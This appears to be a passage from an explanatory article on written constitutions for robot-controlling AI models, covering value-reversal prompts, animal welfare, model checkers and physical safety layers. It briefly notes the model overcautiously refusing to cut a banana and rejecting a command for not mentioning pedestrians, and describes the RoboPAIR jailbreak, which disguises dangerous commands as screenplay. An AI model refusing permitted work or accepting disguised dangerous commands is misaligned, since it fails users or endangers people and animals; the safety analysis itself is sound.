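When the prompt reversed good and bad, long lists of rules did better than the short rule to do what a good person would do. A model needs some idea of goodness to follow the short rule, so the rule fails when that idea is reversed. The model can still check a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" because it requires no idea of goodness. However, the adversarial prompt told the model to keep obeying its constitution. An attacker who could reverse a model's values would probably also tell it to ignore the rules, and then a long list might not help.

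Long lists also have drawbacks. The longest in the table, at nearly 300,000 characters, is about the length of a short novel. A model takes longer to process a prompt of that size, and few people would read the list closely enough to find a bad rule. The researchers point to a list of 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice, as a better compromise. It is about 24 times shorter and averaged 82.3 per cent across the two versions of the test, compared with 84.3 per cent for the longest.

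### A banana, an egg and a green sprout

The researchers also tried a constitution in live video calls. A user put objects on a table and asked whether the robot could use a knife on them. The model correctly allowed it to cut a banana but not a hand, citing the rule "I should avoid harming living things". It also suggested moving the hand first.

In other, odder answers, the model refused to cut the banana on the grounds that it was fragile, and an egg on the grounds that it was a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues don't count the egg as a failure, since some people think it wrong to use animals for food. But eggs from shops are usually unfertilised, so there is no chick to harm, and an objection to egg farming is about how people treat hens. The model applied "living things" to something the rule probably wasn't meant to cover, which is the kind of mistake that common sense was supposed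 to prevent.

The best example of a question about nonhuman life comes from the film *WALL-E*, in which a rubbish-compacting robot finds a green sprout in an old boot. All three judges thought the robot should protect the sprout, and all rejected crushing the sprout and keeping the boot. They disagreed about crushing it along with the other rubbish, although the sprout dies either way. If people's answers are this unstable, a model can't match them perfectly, and a high score doesn't prove that it weighs plants or animals consistently.

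A robot could do well on these tests and still be careless with a cat. The hospital reports describe injuries to people, so questions based on them test whether a model can identify a wet floor as dangerous for schoolchildren, not whether it would spare a hedgehog. The overall scores also combine results for all kinds of victims. A fairer test for animals would use the same scene with a child, a cat and a beetle in turn, with the answers reported separately.

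The generated constitutions also differ in how they treat animals. The list of 32 rules from photographs forbids physical harm and distress to humans but doesn't mention animals. Under a list of 64 rules made in the same way, the robot must prioritise the well-being of "humans and other living beings", which covers both people and ants without ranking them. The science-fiction lists mention sentient beings several times, perhaps because so many of the stories are about whether a machine or an alien counts as one. An animal's protection therefore depends partly on which rules a model happened to keep when it merged the list.

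### Should the model decide the exceptions?

The main argument for leaving exceptions to the model is that nobody has to foresee them. The researchers at York could not list every circumstance in which a care robot should keep the curtains closed. A vision-language model might detect the office block across the street without a written clause about it. It may also recognise a hedgehog that a fixed list of categories would label as debris, and might even infer why a woman was crouching beside the taxi that killed KitKat.

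Sermanet and colleagues argue that a constitution is still useful for models with this much common sense, because models differ in what they know, and the small, fast ones suited to robots may know less about safety. A shared list gives them all the same standard. It also lets people change a robot's behaviour by editing a sentence. One generated rule forbids the robot to touch door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes but could suit a hospital.

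The argument against this approach is that a model's judgement is hard to predict. The model judged the banana acceptable on one occasion and too fragile on another. With a written exception, an engineer can work out beforehand whether the robot will push the cat aside, and the York software can search for conflicts between exceptions. With a model, the engineer can only try many cases and hope that the next one is similar. In the best ordinary results above, the model's answers still differed from people's on about one instruction in nine. Many of the benchmark's questions are probably harder than a household robot's usual tasks, but the exceptions matter in the unusual cases.

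People can also get a model to break its rules. With an attack called RoboPAIR, Alexander Robey and colleagues got models that controlled robots to accept dangerous commands, for example by presenting a command as part of a screenplay. Sermanet and colleagues took seven driving commands from this work and had a second model check them against the camera images. The second model caught five with a plain prompt and no constitution. It caught all seven when the prompt also reminded it that the situation was real and asked it to list good and bad actions first. It also caught all seven with one of the constitutions and none of these additions.

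A check that catches bad commands is useful only if it also lets good ones through. All seven commands were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The model rejected one command to accelerate through an entrance, citing ten rules, because the command didn't mention checking for pedestrians. A checker that strict might reject so many commands that a taxi could hardly move.

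A second model also depends on the information available to it. If someone tells a robot that the parcel on its back is a cake when it is a bomb, no constitution will help unless the robot can inspect the parcel. A prankster could also tell a delivery robot that the cat in the corridor is a toy. The robot should rely on its camera rather than the prankster's word, and the designers could require it to treat anything that looks like an animal as an animal.

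A constitution could sensibly spell out the exceptions that might lead to a death and leave the minor ones to the model. The rule about pushing a living creature aside needs exact conditions, because the creature could be a baby. The model can judge whether to wait for a ladybird or go round it, since a mistake either way does much less harm.

### Robot models in 2026

Newer tests measure whether models notice danger as it develops. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) turns injury reports and safety limits into realistic images and videos, some of which show a safe scene becoming unsafe. The researchers also trained models to reason about the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much it can lift. Noticing danger during a task matters for animals as well as people, because AutoRT's check came before the task began and would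 not have covered a cat that jumped onto the table halfway through.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid robot. One model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and talks to people, while another turns images and words into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a test for the planning model called ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Asking for help is a good response when a rule lacks an exception it needs, provided there is time and someone is available.

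Parada also reports that the planning model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than Google DeepMind's earlier robotics models. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it stops a humanoid when a person is close and resumes work only once the area is clear. These announcements describe stopping only for people and give no figures for animals, so a robot that passes a test for detecting nearby people could still step on a cat.

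### Why a collision limit stays underneath

Google DeepMind doesn't rely on the model alone, even to protect people. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover.

AutoRT already had such layers. Its robots paused when the force on their joints exceeded a threshold, and anyone could stop them with a physical button. A person had to keep every robot in sight unless the workspace was fenced off. Ahn and colleagues added these measures because putting rules in a prompt can't guarantee that a language model will follow them.

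A constitution also applies to the description of an action, not to the movement itself. "Put the cup on the table" breaks no rule, but the arm may hit a cat as it moves. A conventional controller can limit speed and force whatever the task. According to *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, a newsletter article, the 2025 revision of the main safety standard for industrial robots includes requirements for limiting force and keeping robots a safe distance from people. The revision also treats safe collaboration as a property of the whole application, not of the robot, which makes sense because the same arm is more dangerous with a knife than with a sponge.

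Speed is another reason. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². If a model takes two seconds to decide to stop, the robot travels 2.25 metres before stopping. A laser scanner wired directly to the brakes might react in a tenth of a second, and the robot would then stop within 35 centimetres. A shorter constitution or a faster model would reduce the difference, but the robot would still need the quicker system to stop in time for a child who runs out of a doorway.

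The controller's limit on speed and force should be able to stop a movement that the model has approved, and the model should have no way to lift it. If the model decides to push the cat aside to deliver the defibrillator, the controller can still cap how fast and how hard the robot pushes. These caps define "gently" in numbers, which the care-robot rule did not do, and they apply even if the model has mistaken a baby for a cat.

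A collision limit applies equally to a cat and a chair leg, and it may not protect a small animal at all. A ladybird is too low for many scanners to detect and too soft to trigger a force sensor, so the robot could crush it without breaking any physical limit. The model might recognise the ladybird and choose another path, but only if the camera shows it clearly and the constitution gives the model a reason to spare insects.
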